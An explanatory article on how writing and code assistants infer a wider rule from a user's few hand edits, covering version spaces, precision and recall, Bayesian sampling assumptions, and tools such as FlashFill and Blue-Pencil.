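# How assistants should generalize a user's few edits into wider changes

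## What does it mean to generalize from a few edits?

Generalizing from edits means using a few changes a person made by hand to infer a wider change they would also want. Writing assistants and code editors both attempt this. The user gives an example instead of an instruction, and the software has to fill in whatever the example leaves open, which is usually a lot.

A hypothetical company report uses the word "customers" 30 times. Twelve of these are in the chapter on legal services. In the other chapters, 5 are in quotations or official names and 13 are in ordinary text. The user changes two in the legal chapter to "clients" and stops. An assistant must then infer a general rule for what to change and where, using only these two demonstrated edits. A demonstrated edit is a change the user made by hand, which is available to the software as the text before and after the change.

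Several readings fit those two edits equally well.

| Reading | What changes | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | every "customers" becomes "clients" | 30 |
| Rule B | the same, except in quotations and official names | 25 |
| Rule C | the same, but only in the legal chapter | 12 |
| Formal wording | informal words give way to formal ones everywhere | no fixed number |

(The counts include the two places the writer has already changed.)

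Rule C makes sense because lawyers have clients and shops have customers. A copy-editor told that the company had a new house style would probably assume Rule B. The two edits fit Rules A and B equally well, because the legal chapter contains no quotations or official names that the writer could have left unchanged. If the writer wants formal wording, "customers" is only where they started, and "get in touch with" should become "contact" as well. Or the writer may have wanted only those two changes.

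Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, traced this kind of uncertainty to a search that the user does by eye and the software has no access to. Suppose a user wants to delete all their BASIC programs from a list of three files. They pick out A.BAS and A1.BAS and leave LETTER.TXT. The patterns A\*.BAS, A\*.\* and \*.BAS, where the asterisk stands for any characters, all select the same two files. They select different files only when the list includes one such as A.TXT or B.BAS. Halbert wrote that a system can guess among the patterns but can never guarantee the right one. A writer who scrolls through a chapter and picks out two words has done the same kind of search. The version space, which is the set of all rules that fit the examples so far, still includes every row of the table here.

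Often the writer should simply say what they want. But Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next Edit Prediction* that programmers have to stop working on the code to describe a change to a chat assistant, and the same presumably goes for someone in the middle of a chapter. Yet when the writer leaves things unsaid, the assistant is more likely to get them wrong. *WordInferBench* (2026) measures this for formatting in Word documents, with 280 editing tasks that each come in several versions. In one version the instruction lists every change to make, while in another the agent has to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. The best of six agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, passed 62.9% of the tasks with everything spelled out and 40.7% when it had to infer. The gap is only indirect evidence about the "customers" case, because those agents did receive an instruction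 and were matching existing formatting rather than extending someone's edits.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than language models. Smith's *Pygmalion* describes a 1975 system in which a programmer defined a function by working through one case on the screen, such as the factorial of 6, while the machine recorded the steps. Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology* lists it as the first system for programming by demonstration and dates that phrase to 1978. Halbert's 1984 thesis used the name "programming by example" and summarized the idea as "Do What I Did." The same year, Nix's *Editing by example* applied the idea to text. The user supplied a few examples of a change, and the editor generalized them into a program for the rest of the document. Sixteen people attended the first workshop on the subject, held at Apple in March 1992. In a list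 of definitions for the field, Myers, Smith and colleagues treated the two names as synonyms but recorded some disagreement about how broadly the terms should apply. They called generalization the primary challenge of such systems, and Lieberman, in *Your Wish is My Command*, later called it the central problem.

Plain recording avoids that problem but can do less as a result. A macro that repeats exactly what the user did will retype "clients" wherever the cursor is. Halbert noted that users seldom want to do precisely the same thing again.

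### What, where and whether

An assistant that extends the writer's two edits has to decide what the change is, where it applies, and whether to make it without being asked. It can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

Identifying the change is usually easy for a word swap, but someone still has to decide whether the singular "customer" should also become "client", and whether the swap is part of a general move towards formal wording.

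A rule's scope is the set of places it covers. Rules A, B and C make the same change and differ only in scope. Lu and colleagues make the same division in their coding task, where a model uses recent edits to predict the location and content of the programmer's next edit. Product makers call this prediction a next-edit suggestion. A tool's reach can determine the scope before anyone has thought about it. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) explain in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* that suggestions in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at first worked only in a small window around the cursor, and that the newer version can propose edits anywhere in the file. A writing assistant with a small window would behave much as if the writer had meant rule C, whichever rule the writer actually meant.

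An assistant also has to decide whether to act on its guess. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers imagines a user who drags two files ending in ".ps" to the trash, after which the system asks whether it should delete the other files with that ending. The system has guessed what to do and where, but it leaves the decision to the user. According to *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of security problems in next-edit tools, the models behind these tools can also return an empty result, so the programmer sees no suggestion when none seems relevant. In the case of the report, an assistant might be right that the writer wants rule B and still do harm by changing 23 more words while a colleague is proofreading the document.

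### Three tasks that look alike

People use "apply my edit elsewhere" to describe technically very different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The oldest kind of generalization is repeating the same change. The text to find and its replacement stay more or less constant, and the difficulty is deciding where to apply the change. Cypher's *Eager* gives the example of someone who wants double quotes instead of italics in a bibliography and has to change every entry by hand. Rules A, B and C are all of this kind.

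Another way to generalize an edit is to update the passages that depend on it. One edit can make other sentences false or out of date, even if they don't contain the edited words. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. Sentences that call the dataset "medium-scale" or "neither tiny nor sprawling" then need revision, but search-and-replace won't find them. Kruthof therefore sorts the sentences of each test paper into those that state the edited fact, those whose meaning depends on it, and those that an editor must leave alone. Such dependence seems common in papers of this kind. In an automated check of 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets, 74 contained a descriptive claim that depended on a number. In the company report, the glossary might define a customer as "anyone who buys from us". Once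 the legal chapter uses "client", someone has to write a new glossary entry, and the two demonstrated edits don't supply its wording.

Both of these are forms of propagation, which means applying a change made in one place to other places that call for it. Applying a user's taste to new text is not propagation, because that text does not exist yet. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) describe a user who rewrites an assistant's summary as bullet points. The assistant should infer that this user likes bullet points and write the next summary that way, even if the next document is about something else. They warn that edits leave the preference unstated and can be interpreted in different ways, and that tastes vary with the occasion, since a user may want an informal email to a relative but a formal one to a colleague. If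 the writer of the company report wanted formal wording, the assistant has to carry that preference over as soon as it drafts a new chapter.

The three tasks overlap in practice, since a writer who swaps one word may want all of them done. They differ a good deal in what the edits determine. When the assistant repeats an edit, the new wording is already set. When it follows an edit through, the edit sets only the fact or term that other passages must now fit. When it applies a taste inferred from the edits, they determine neither where to make further changes nor how to word them.

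### Four ways to go wrong

Overgeneralization means applying a rule or preference where the user does not want it. If the assistant adopts rule A when the writer meant rule B, it changes "customers" to "clients" even in a quoted complaint from 2019, whose author never used that word. Find-and-replace has produced similar errors for decades without inferring anything. Language Log's *It was as if a light had been Nookd…* reported in 2012 on a 99-cent electronic edition of *War and Peace* in which every "kindle" had become "Nook". Time's *War and Peace E-book Readers Find a Surprise in Their Nooks* quotes a passage in which an officer sits down by a bonfire that "the soldiers had Nookd on the road." The publisher had probably prepared the book for Amazon's Kindle, then replaced the product's name with that of its rival, the Nook. The change was sensible for the product name but was applied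 too widely. Matching whole words and capital letters would have prevented this error, but those checks can't catch every such error. A reader who used to copy-edit engineering reports commented that "login" was wrong as a verb and right as a noun, so every instance had to be checked. Rule B also requires checking the context, since "customers" is spelled the same inside and outside quotations.

A missed change is one the user would want but the assistant doesn't make. If the writer meant rule B and the assistant stops at the end of the legal chapter, "customers" remains in 13 places. The glossary entry would also be a missed change, and a harder one to notice.

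Meaning drift is an unwanted change in what a text says during editing. It happens most easily when the assistant rewrites a whole sentence to change one word. For example, an assistant replacing "customers" with "clients" might turn "Most customers renew their contracts" into "Clients renew their contracts". The swap is right, but dropping "most" makes the claim stronger than the company can support.

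Missed intent means inferring the wrong reason for an edit and therefore applying the wrong rule, even if consistently. Suppose the writer wanted formal wording. The assistant applies rule B correctly in all 25 places, but the informal phrase "get in touch" remains in the report. No individual replacement looks like a mistake, so a writer who checks them one by one may well approve them all.

### Counting the errors

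Precision and recall measure the first pair of errors. Precision is the share of the assistant's changes that the writer wanted, and recall is the share of the writer's wanted changes that the assistant made. If the assistant applies rule A and the writer meant rule C, 12 of the 30 changes are wanted, so precision is 0.40. Recall is 1.00, because the 30 changes include all 12 wanted ones. If the assistant applies rule C and the writer meant rule A, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.40.

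| The assistant applies | The writer meant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Rule B | 25/30 = 0.83 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Rule A | Rule C | 12/30 = 0.40 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| Rule B | Rule C | 12/25 = 0.48 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| Rule C | Rule B | 12/12 = 1.00 | 12/25 = 0.48 |
| Rule C | Rule A | 12/12 = 1.00 | 12/30 = 0.40 |

Overgeneralization lowers precision, and missed changes lower recall. *On the Fly Synthesis of Edit Suggestions* (Miltner, Gulwani and colleagues, 2019) reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 1.0 for a system that proposes repeated edits in program code. About one suggestion in nine was wrong, and the system missed none of the edits it should have found. Generalizing edits is easier in code than in prose because code's syntax distinguishes a quoted string from a variable name.

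Researchers often fold the two measures into one score, and the weights then matter. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) follows the usual practice for grammar tools and counts precision as twice as important as recall, on the grounds that a tool should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure. The score, known as F0.5, is

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

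Applying rule A when the writer meant C scores 0.45, and applying C when the writer meant A scores 0.77. An evenly weighted score would give both 0.57. Whether the uneven weighting suits a writer depends on the document. A grammar tool that misses a comma splice leaves the text no worse, but an assistant that changes only half the instances of a term leaves "customers" and "clients" side by side. In a contract, a reader could reasonably think these were two groups of people.

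Averages like these can also hide where the errors are. Using rule A in place of rule B gives a precision of 0.83 but changes all 5 quotations and official names outside the legal chapter. A scorer who checks only whether "clients" has replaced "customers" will miss any drift in meaning. Missed intent is hard to count because both measures require a list of the changes the writer wanted. When the writer wants more formal wording, no such list exists, and two careful editors asked to make one would probably disagree.

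## Why do a few edits fit many rules?

The writer's two edits eliminate any rule that leaves those two words unchanged or turns them into something other than "clients". The rules that still fit can give different results for the other 28 places.

### Striking out rules

A system finds a version space by starting with every rule it can express and striking out each one that contradicts an example. Suppose the company report has six chapters and the assistant can express only seven rules, one that swaps the word everywhere and six that each swap it in a single chapter. The two edits in the legal chapter contradict the five rules about other chapters and leave Rule A and Rule C. A third edit in the legal chapter would strike out neither, while one edit in any other chapter would strike out Rule C.

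A few well-chosen examples can be more useful than many similar ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a test of this on language models. For each task, the researchers built one pool of ten examples that several rules could explain and another pool of ten that pointed more clearly to a single rule. The models saw two, four or eight examples from one pool. They did better with the clearer examples, and the gap generally widened as they saw more examples.

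Seven rules are too few for the report because they don't include Rule B. If the assistant also has an option to skip quotations and official names, it can express 14 rules, of which four fit the two edits: A, B, C, and a version of C with that exception. This version makes the same 12 changes as C, since the legal chapter has no quotations or official names. Each further option of this kind, such as skipping headings, tables, or footnotes, doubles the number of rules that fit, as long as neither edit was in text the option would skip. With ten options, the assistant could express 7,168 rules, and 2,048 of them would fit.

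In real systems, far more rules can fit. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after the user types an example or two. In one case from the paper, the user turns "323-708-7700" into "(323) 708-7700". A rule that puts brackets around whatever comes before the first hyphen would fit. The user then turns "555.988.0139" into "(555) 988.0139". That rule no longer fits, because the second number has no hyphen. Bracketing the first three characters still fits, and so does bracketing the first run of digits. These two rules would give different results for a number that starts with a two-digit code.

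Systems of this type can have up to 10^50 programs to keep track of. That is too many to list, so they store the interchangeable parts and the ways of combining them, in what is called a version space algebra. Similarly, a menu with ten starters, ten mains and ten desserts describes 1,000 meals in 30 lines. Each new example can only shrink the set of possible programs, so Le and colleagues speed up the search by looking only among the programs that fitted the previous examples.

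### When an assistant can express almost any rule

The two edits allow at most 2^28 scopes, or about 268 million, because each of the 28 untouched places could be in or out. If the assistant can express every one of these combinations, it has learned nothing about the rest of the report. Each untouched place is in exactly half of them, so counting them gives even odds everywhere. An assistant can generalize only if something besides the examples, which researchers call an inductive bias, favors some rules over others.

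One way to supply a bias is to keep the rule language small. A tool that can only swap a word throughout a document or a chapter will never guess a stranger rule, but it will fail whenever the writer wants one. *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) compared two older systems, Foofah and Prose, that search a fixed set of operations for rearranging tables. Each did better on the examples collected for it than on those collected for the other. Foofah's average accuracy was 57.1% and Prose's was 47.3%. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 79.7% by writing programs with no such restriction. It still often failed on ambiguous tasks, including some that a human engineer might have understood.

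The rule may also depend on something outside the edited text. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with teaching experience check AI-written feedback on students' programs. In about 70% of 178 episodes, the participants worked with the student's code as well as the message, and the same message could be right for one student and wrong for another. The researchers conclude that a revision "shows what should change but not when it should recur". A system that looked only at the messages could not express the condition the participants were using. Similarly, the writer of the company report might want "clients" only for people with a signed contract, and searching for a word or a chapter would not identify those people.

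A language model can state almost any rule that a person can, so the range of rules that could fit a user's few edits is very wide. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that differ on other inputs. Rules in ordinary language are at least as varied as Python programs, and they can also be vague, such as "sound more formal".

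### Ranking the rules that fit

The usual remedy is to rank the rules that fit the edits and apply the highest-ranked one. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, describes ranking functions that prefer the "simplest" or "most likely" program.

Simple rules are often broad, because every exception makes a rule longer. Rule A is the shortest of the three and makes the most changes. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) encountered an extreme case in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*. They worked with regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, and their texts were strings of zeros and ones. The shortest pattern that fits any set of such strings is the one that matches every string. A system that preferred short patterns would always have returned that one, so they could not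 rank patterns by length.

Preferring common rules avoids this, but it replaces one writer's wishes with those of past writers. If half of all writers who make a change like this one want Rule A, then Rule A may well be the best single guess, but it is wrong for the other half. The finished document looks equally tidy whether the guess is right or wrong. Le and colleagues write that ranking "is not a complete solution". They point out that someone with a small spreadsheet can look over the results and correct them, but that this becomes cumbersome or impossible with a large one. They quote the Excel author John Walkenbach, who expected many users to glance at a few filled cells and assume the feature had worked.

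Language models favor some rules over others, even though nobody wrote those preferences down. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model combines the examples into a summary, giving more weight to features that have tended to be useful for finding what things have in common. If that is right, a model's ranking of possible rules reflects what usually matters in its training data. This is a sensible default, but it is a poor guide when a writer has unusual reasons for their edits.

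Chan and Cotterell measured how far such preferences can be trusted. For each of 1,114 hidden Python functions, they sampled programs from a language model and grouped those that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. They took each group's share of the total weight as the model's confidence in it. All six models were overconfident, in that the leading group was right far less often than its share implied. The researchers then obtained the correct output for chosen inputs until one group held more than half the weight. Even so, between 34% and 63% of runs ended on a wrong program. They prove that, with exact calculations, this happens when a wrong group starts with more weight than the right one and no answer contradicts it. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and people may not find the hidden functions natural. Stronger models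 may well do better, but further examples will not correct a bad ranking if they all fit the favored rule.

A strong default can also outweigh the examples. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images after seeing five solved examples. When asked to state the rule, the models often gave a generic one, such as picking the most prominent object. Those that named the right rule often failed to follow it. Editing prose is a very different task, but an assistant that correctly describes the writer's rule could presumably still apply another.

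### Putting numbers on the three rules

Bayes' rule combines a preference among rules with the evidence of the edits. Each rule has a prior, its probability before any edit, and a likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular edits if that rule is what the writer wants. The posterior is the probability after the edits:

posterior = prior × likelihood / (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the rules).

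The priors in this example are 0.5 for Rule A, 0.3 for Rule B and 0.2 for Rule C, with the other readings left aside for now. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the idea that writers more often want a word changed everywhere than in one chapter.

Now suppose the writer picked the two places at random from all the places they want changed. Under Rule A there are 30 such places, so the chance of picking these two is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. Under Rule B it is 1/625, and under Rule C 1/144. (This lets the writer pick the same place twice, but forbidding that hardly changes the result.) Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00056, 0.00048 and 0.00139, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.57. Rule C had the lowest prior but now has by far the highest posterior, because if the writer wanted the word changed throughout the report, two random picks would be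 somewhat unlikely to both fall in the legal chapter.

Researchers call this the size principle. Among the rules that fit, those that cover fewer places gain more probability from each example. A third random pick in the legal chapter would raise Rule C's probability to 0.75, even though it wouldn't eliminate any rule.

Suppose instead that the writer opened the report at the legal chapter and changed the first two occurrences they met. They would have changed the same two under Rule A, Rule B or Rule C, so the likelihoods are equal and the posteriors stay at the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two cases differ only in how the writer came to those places, and the text before and after the edits does not show that.

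How the writer chose which places to edit affects what the assistant should do. To judge a single place, the assistant can add up the probabilities of all the rules that would change it. For the 13 places in ordinary text outside the legal chapter, those are Rules A and B. Their total is 0.43 if the writer picked at random and 0.80 if they took the first two they came to. An assistant that makes any change with a probability above one half would change all 13 places in the second case and none in the first.

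### How did the writer come to those places?

The assumption that examples are random picks from the wanted places is known as strong sampling. Under weak sampling, an example only shows which rules fit. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat these as two ends of a scale. In their model each example has a probability θ of being a strong sample, and its likelihood under a rule it fits is

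(1 − θ) / (number of possible places) + θ / (number of places the rule covers).

With the 30 occurrences of "customers" as the possible places, the two edits give these posteriors:

| How the writer came to the two places | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were the first two the writer met (θ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Halfway between (θ = 0.5) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| The writer picked at random from the wanted places (θ = 1) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

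(The middle row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Rule C overtakes Rule A when θ is about 0.39, and nobody has a good way to measure θ for a particular writer at a given time.

A low value seems more realistic for ordinary editing, because people usually work through a document in order and their edits cluster. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone learning how strong beer is, whose first two beers are the same brand. That person learns almost nothing new from the second beer, and two edits in neighboring sentences are similar. An assistant that treats them as independent random picks will be too sure that the writer wants a narrow rule, and will probably miss changes the writer wanted.

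A writer may expect an assistant to draw the same conclusions from a few examples as a person would, but the evidence on what people assume is mixed. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle across a varied collection of datasets. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when told that the examples were strong samples, but still not consistently. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most people fell somewhere between the two extremes, and individuals differed a great deal. So two colleagues could reasonably expect different changes to follow from the same pair of edits.

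The size principle also needs a prior, because without one the top-ranked reading would always be that the writer wanted only the changes already made. No rule that fits a set of edits can cover fewer places than "these and nothing else". Here that reading covers two places, so its likelihood under strong sampling is 1/4. Even with a prior of just 0.01, and the priors of the other three readings scaled down to make room, its posterior is 0.51.

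OpenAI's o1-mini model has behaved rather like this. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave it one to four numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and asked which other numbers up to 100 belonged with them. People readily generalized from a single number, but o1-mini mostly stuck to the number it had seen. The researchers compared both with versions of a Bayesian model, using a measure of mismatch from 0 to 1. The version without a prior was the closest to o1-mini (0.42) and the furthest from people (0.66). The version without the size principle was the furthest from o1-mini (0.65) but matched people slightly better than the standard model did (0.33 against 0.36). The study used numbers and a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would treat the company report, but it does suggest that a model and its user can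 draw different conclusions from the same few examples.

### The places the writer left alone

An editor's log also records where the writer changed nothing. Suppose that before reaching the legal chapter, the writer read an earlier one with four ordinary uses of "customers" and left them all alone. Rule C requires no changes to those uses, but if the writer was following Rule A or B, they missed four changes in a row.

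How much the untouched words matter depends on how closely the writer was reading. With the same priors, if the writer catches nine out of ten changes they want, the chance of missing all four is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, and Rule C's probability rises from 0.20 to more than 0.99. If they skim and catch only one in five, the chance of missing all four is 0.8^4, or 0.41, and Rule C's probability rises only to 0.38. If they never opened the earlier chapter, the untouched words there are no evidence.

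Software can record which page was on the screen, but not whether anyone was reading it. Tang and colleagues had the same problem with their screen recordings. The student's code and the message were on the screen together, so when someone didn't click on the code, the researchers could say only that the person hadn't interacted with it.

The legal chapter has ten more uses of "customers", which the writer left unchanged. Rules A, B and C would change all ten, so this doesn't help the assistant choose among the three. If the writer read to the end of the chapter, leaving the ten unchanged suggests they wanted only two changes. It isn't evidence for any reading if they were interrupted after the second edit, or stopped because they expected the assistant to take over.

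Explicit negative examples are much stronger evidence than words the user left untouched. In the regular-expression study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using an ordinary synthesizer (a program that infers patterns from examples) got the right pattern in 48% of tasks when they could give only strings that matched. A second group, who could also give strings that should not match, succeeded in 97%. But those people had deliberately marked each string as a non-match, and several found it hard work. Leaving a word untouched takes no effort, so it is hard to tell what the writer meant by it.

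### Edits chosen to teach

Strong sampling treats the writer's choice of places as random. A helpful teacher instead chooses examples that will get the point across, and a learner who knows this can infer more from them. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. Vaithilingam and colleagues explain it with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. A speaker who may use only one word says "glasses". Taken literally, the word fits two of the faces. But a speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat", so the listener picks the face that has only glasses.

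A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces a probability of 1/2, while one who hears "hat" is certain that the speaker means the face with the hat. A speaker who wants to be understood chooses each word in proportion to the probability that this listener would pick the right face. For the face with glasses and a hat, the speaker says "glasses" one time in three and "hat" two times in three. For the face with only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses". A listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "glasses" therefore compares the probabilities of hearing that word for each face, 1 and 1/3, and gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4.

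The same reasoning applies to the report. A writer teaching Rule A would do well to change a "customers" inside a quotation, since no other rule allows it, and one teaching Rule B would change one in ordinary text outside the legal chapter. This writer did neither, so with the same priors as before, and with every "customers" as a possible example, the posteriors for Rules A, B and C are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.72. This favors Rule C even more than random picking did.

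Pragmatic inference worked well in the user study. Vaithilingam and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly graduate students, and showed each of them a target pattern. Participants typed example strings to help a "robot" guess the pattern, and the robot updated its guess after each string. They did this for four patterns with two robots, without knowing how the robots differed. One robot used pragmatic inference, and the other picked at random among the patterns that fitted the examples. Half the participants could give only matching strings, and the other half could also give non-matching ones.

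| Examples allowed | Pragmatic robot | Random choice among patterns that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 tasks (95%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Matching and non-matching | 59 of 60 (98%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |

Participants needed a median of two examples to teach the pragmatic robot a pattern and five to teach the other robot, and 26 of the 30 preferred the pragmatic one. When the other robot kept guessing wrong, five people wondered what they were doing wrong, though all five had taught the pragmatic robot the same pattern.

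These differences are large, but the baseline was random choice, which is easy to beat. A commercial tool would at least have a decent ranking. The robots also had only 350 patterns to choose from, because the calculation considers every pattern together with every possible example and quickly becomes too slow. No one could list all the rules a writer might have in mind for a report.

The bigger doubt is whether people editing a document behave like the study's participants, who knew the target, knew that something was learning from them, and could watch its guesses. A writer who changes "customers" to "clients" is usually just fixing the report. They may not have decided on a rule yet, and they have no reason to choose edits that would distinguish one rule from another. Even in the study, four participants typed as many matching strings as they could without looking at the robot's guesses.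 If an assistant assumes the writer is teaching it, it will take an unedited "customers" in a quotation as a hint that the rule excludes quotations, when the writer just hadn't got that far.

The assumption becomes more plausible once the assistant has shown its guess. If a writer sees the assistant propose changes only in the legal chapter and then changes one "customers" by hand in another chapter, the writer probably intends that edit as a signal to the assistant.

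## How do editing tools find where else a change applies?

The easiest way to settle where a change applies is to have the user mark the places first. *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions* (Miller and Myers, 2001) describes a text editor that works this way. The user selects a set of similar passages, called records, such as the nine entries of a bibliography, either by hand or by typing a pattern that matches them. Whatever the user then does in one record happens in all the others at once.

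The editor still has to guess the matching spot in each record. Suppose each record is a line of Java code that declares a variable, and the user selects "int" in "public int x". That could mean the word "int", the second word, or the variable's type. The editor rules out the word "int", because some other lines don't contain it, and chooses the type. It chooses from a list, made before editing starts, of features that every record contains. Features that occur exactly once per record come first, because they identify a spot without counting. When the user selects something, the editor uses the first feature on the list that fits.

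The user sees each guess before any text changes, because the selection appears in every record at once. In one example, the user clicks just before the last four digits of a phone number that has no area code. The editor's guess is "before the second number", which is wrong for phone numbers with an area code. The user then clicks in one of those instead, and the new guess works for the whole list. The user can also select a second example or deselect a wrong one.

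Miller and Myers tested the editor on eight undergraduates, who each did three reformatting tasks after a short tutorial. Of the 188 selections they made, 158 (84%) were correct in every record after a single example, and the rest needed one or two more examples. In two of the tasks, the average user was faster with the editor than by hand when there were more than about four records. In the third, which involved a bibliography, the threshold was about eight.

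They also left at least one mistake in the text slightly more often, in 8 of 24 sessions with the tool against 5 of 24 by hand. Most of the mistakes with the tool came from names that broke the pattern, such as "Hayes-Roth" and "Red Sox", where the editor had selected only half the name and the user hadn't noticed. The comparison slightly favors editing by hand, because users edited only three records that way but seven or nine with the tool. Miller and Myers were already looking for ways to draw attention to such odd cases.

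In the company report, simultaneous editing would save the writer some typing, but the writer would still have to work out the full scope of the change. A search for "customers" would give 30 records, and the writer would have to deselect those in quotations, in official names, and perhaps in every chapter but one.

### Recordings and filled cells

SMARTedit, which Tessa Lau and colleagues developed at about the same time, learns from a recorded demonstration. The user switches on a recorder and makes the change once, and the system works out which general actions could explain each step. Moving the cursor to a comma, for instance, could mean going to the next comma or to the tenth character of the line. More demonstrations narrow down the possible actions. Miltner and colleagues point out that users of systems that learn from demonstrations have to remember to enter a special mode, and usually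 have to start again after a mistake.

FlashFill, the Excel feature that fills in a column, learns from pairs of original text and the text the user typed to replace it. From these it learns a program for changing a cell, but not which cells to change. Miltner and colleagues describe a list of authors in which the user shortens middle names, so that "Arthur Charles Clarke" becomes "Arthur C. Clarke". FlashFill also changes names that have no middle name, such as Alexandre Dumas, and gets them wrong. The solution was to learn a second program that checks whether a cell resembles the examples before the first one changes it.

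### How Blue-Pencil learns from ordinary editing

Miltner and colleagues built that check into Blue-Pencil, a system that needs neither marked records nor a recording. It runs in the background while someone edits and makes a suggestion when it detects a repeated change.

The main example in the Blue-Pencil paper comes from a real case. A program has four lines that each fetch a list of attributes. A programmer adds a filter to one of them so that only valid attributes remain. She writes the function that checks validity, adds the same filter to a nearby line, and thinks she has finished. Blue-Pencil then marks the other two lines, much earlier in the file, which still lack the filter.

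At least two rules fit the edits she made by hand:

| Code in the line | Edited by hand? | Rule 1: filter any expression containing `node` | Rule 2: filter any `Attrs()` result stored in a new variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `node.Attrs()` | yes | changes | changes |
| `node.Parent.Attrs()` | yes | changes | changes |
| `child.Attrs()` | no | leaves alone | changes |
| `selectedNode.Attrs()` | no | leaves alone | changes |

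The programmer wanted the second rule. The first would have missed both remaining lines and could have added filters to other code that contains `node`.

Blue-Pencil has to work out which keystrokes belong to which change before it can compare rules. The programmer made 14 small edits to add the filter the first time, because she typed it out, but only seven the second time, because she copied the text and adapted it. Between the two, she wrote the function that checks validity, which isn't part of the repeated change.

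Blue-Pencil handles this by storing the editing history as a graph. Each version of the document is a point, and an arrow from any version to a later one represents a possible edit. The arrow that spans all 14 small edits and the arrow that spans all seven represent the same kind of change, even though the keystrokes were quite different. The example has 56 versions, so there are 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 possible arrows, and far more ways of grouping them.

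Most of these arrows are useless, because they start or end in the middle of a word. Blue-Pencil therefore processes new versions in half-second batches and discards a version if the next edit falls in the same spot, which suggests that the user was still typing. It then converts each remaining edit into a list of numbers, with similar edits getting similar numbers, and compares each new edit with only the five closest earlier ones.

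For each group of similar edits, Blue-Pencil tries to learn two small programs: a guard, which picks out the places to change, and a transformation, which produces the new text for each place. For code, it learns both using Refazer, a 2017 system that learns code changes from examples. Refazer works on the syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure, so a guard can match any call to `Attrs()`, whatever comes before it. A transformation combines fixed text with pieces copied from the old code, so the new filter uses `child` in one line and `selectedNode` in another.

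Several pairs of programs usually fit, so Blue-Pencil ranks them. It first drops any guard or transformation that scores below a minimum. It then looks for a small set of programs that explains the whole editing history, starting with the one that explains the most. This favors a program that explains a complete change over several that explain parts of it. In one session, a programmer deleted the same block of code in two places, one statement at a time. Without this second step, Blue-Pencil suggested deleting a single statement in the third place, or deleting the start of a conditional block but leaving its brackets behind.

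### What the tests of Blue-Pencil measured

Miltner and colleagues replayed 37 recorded editing sessions through Blue-Pencil. In 22 of them, two professional programmers re-created changes from existing projects. Ten came from one of the researchers, and the other five contained no repeated edits. The researchers also switched off one part of the system at a time:

| Version of Blue-Pencil | Suggestions | Wrong | Precision | Average time |
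|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 206 | 23 | 0.89 | 199 ms |
| Compares all edits, not just similar ones | 206 | 23 | 0.89 | 501 ms |
| Doesn't look for the shortest explanation | 234 | 51 | 0.78 | 222 ms |
| Keeps half-typed versions | 313 | 134 | 0.57 | 952 ms |
| Has no minimum score | 998 | 815 | 0.18 | 300 ms |

Every version found all the right changes (recall was 1.0), so the difficulty was excluding wrong ones. Requiring a minimum score removed most of them. The complete system still made 23 wrong suggestions, all while the programmer was partway through an edit, and they disappeared once the edit was finished.

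The perfect recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested Blue-Pencil only on 21 repeated changes that Refazer could learn in theory. They worked out how many examples each change would need and stopped once Blue-Pencil had received that many. Recall of 1.0 therefore means that it found every edit it could have found. The programmer would still have to make 49 of the 135 edits by hand before Blue-Pencil could offer the other 86.

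In a three-month field study at Microsoft, about 25 programmers used the tool each week. They reported more than 30 problems with wrong or missing suggestions, though only one person found the wrong ones annoying. Many people didn't notice the suggestions until the team underlined the code in green.

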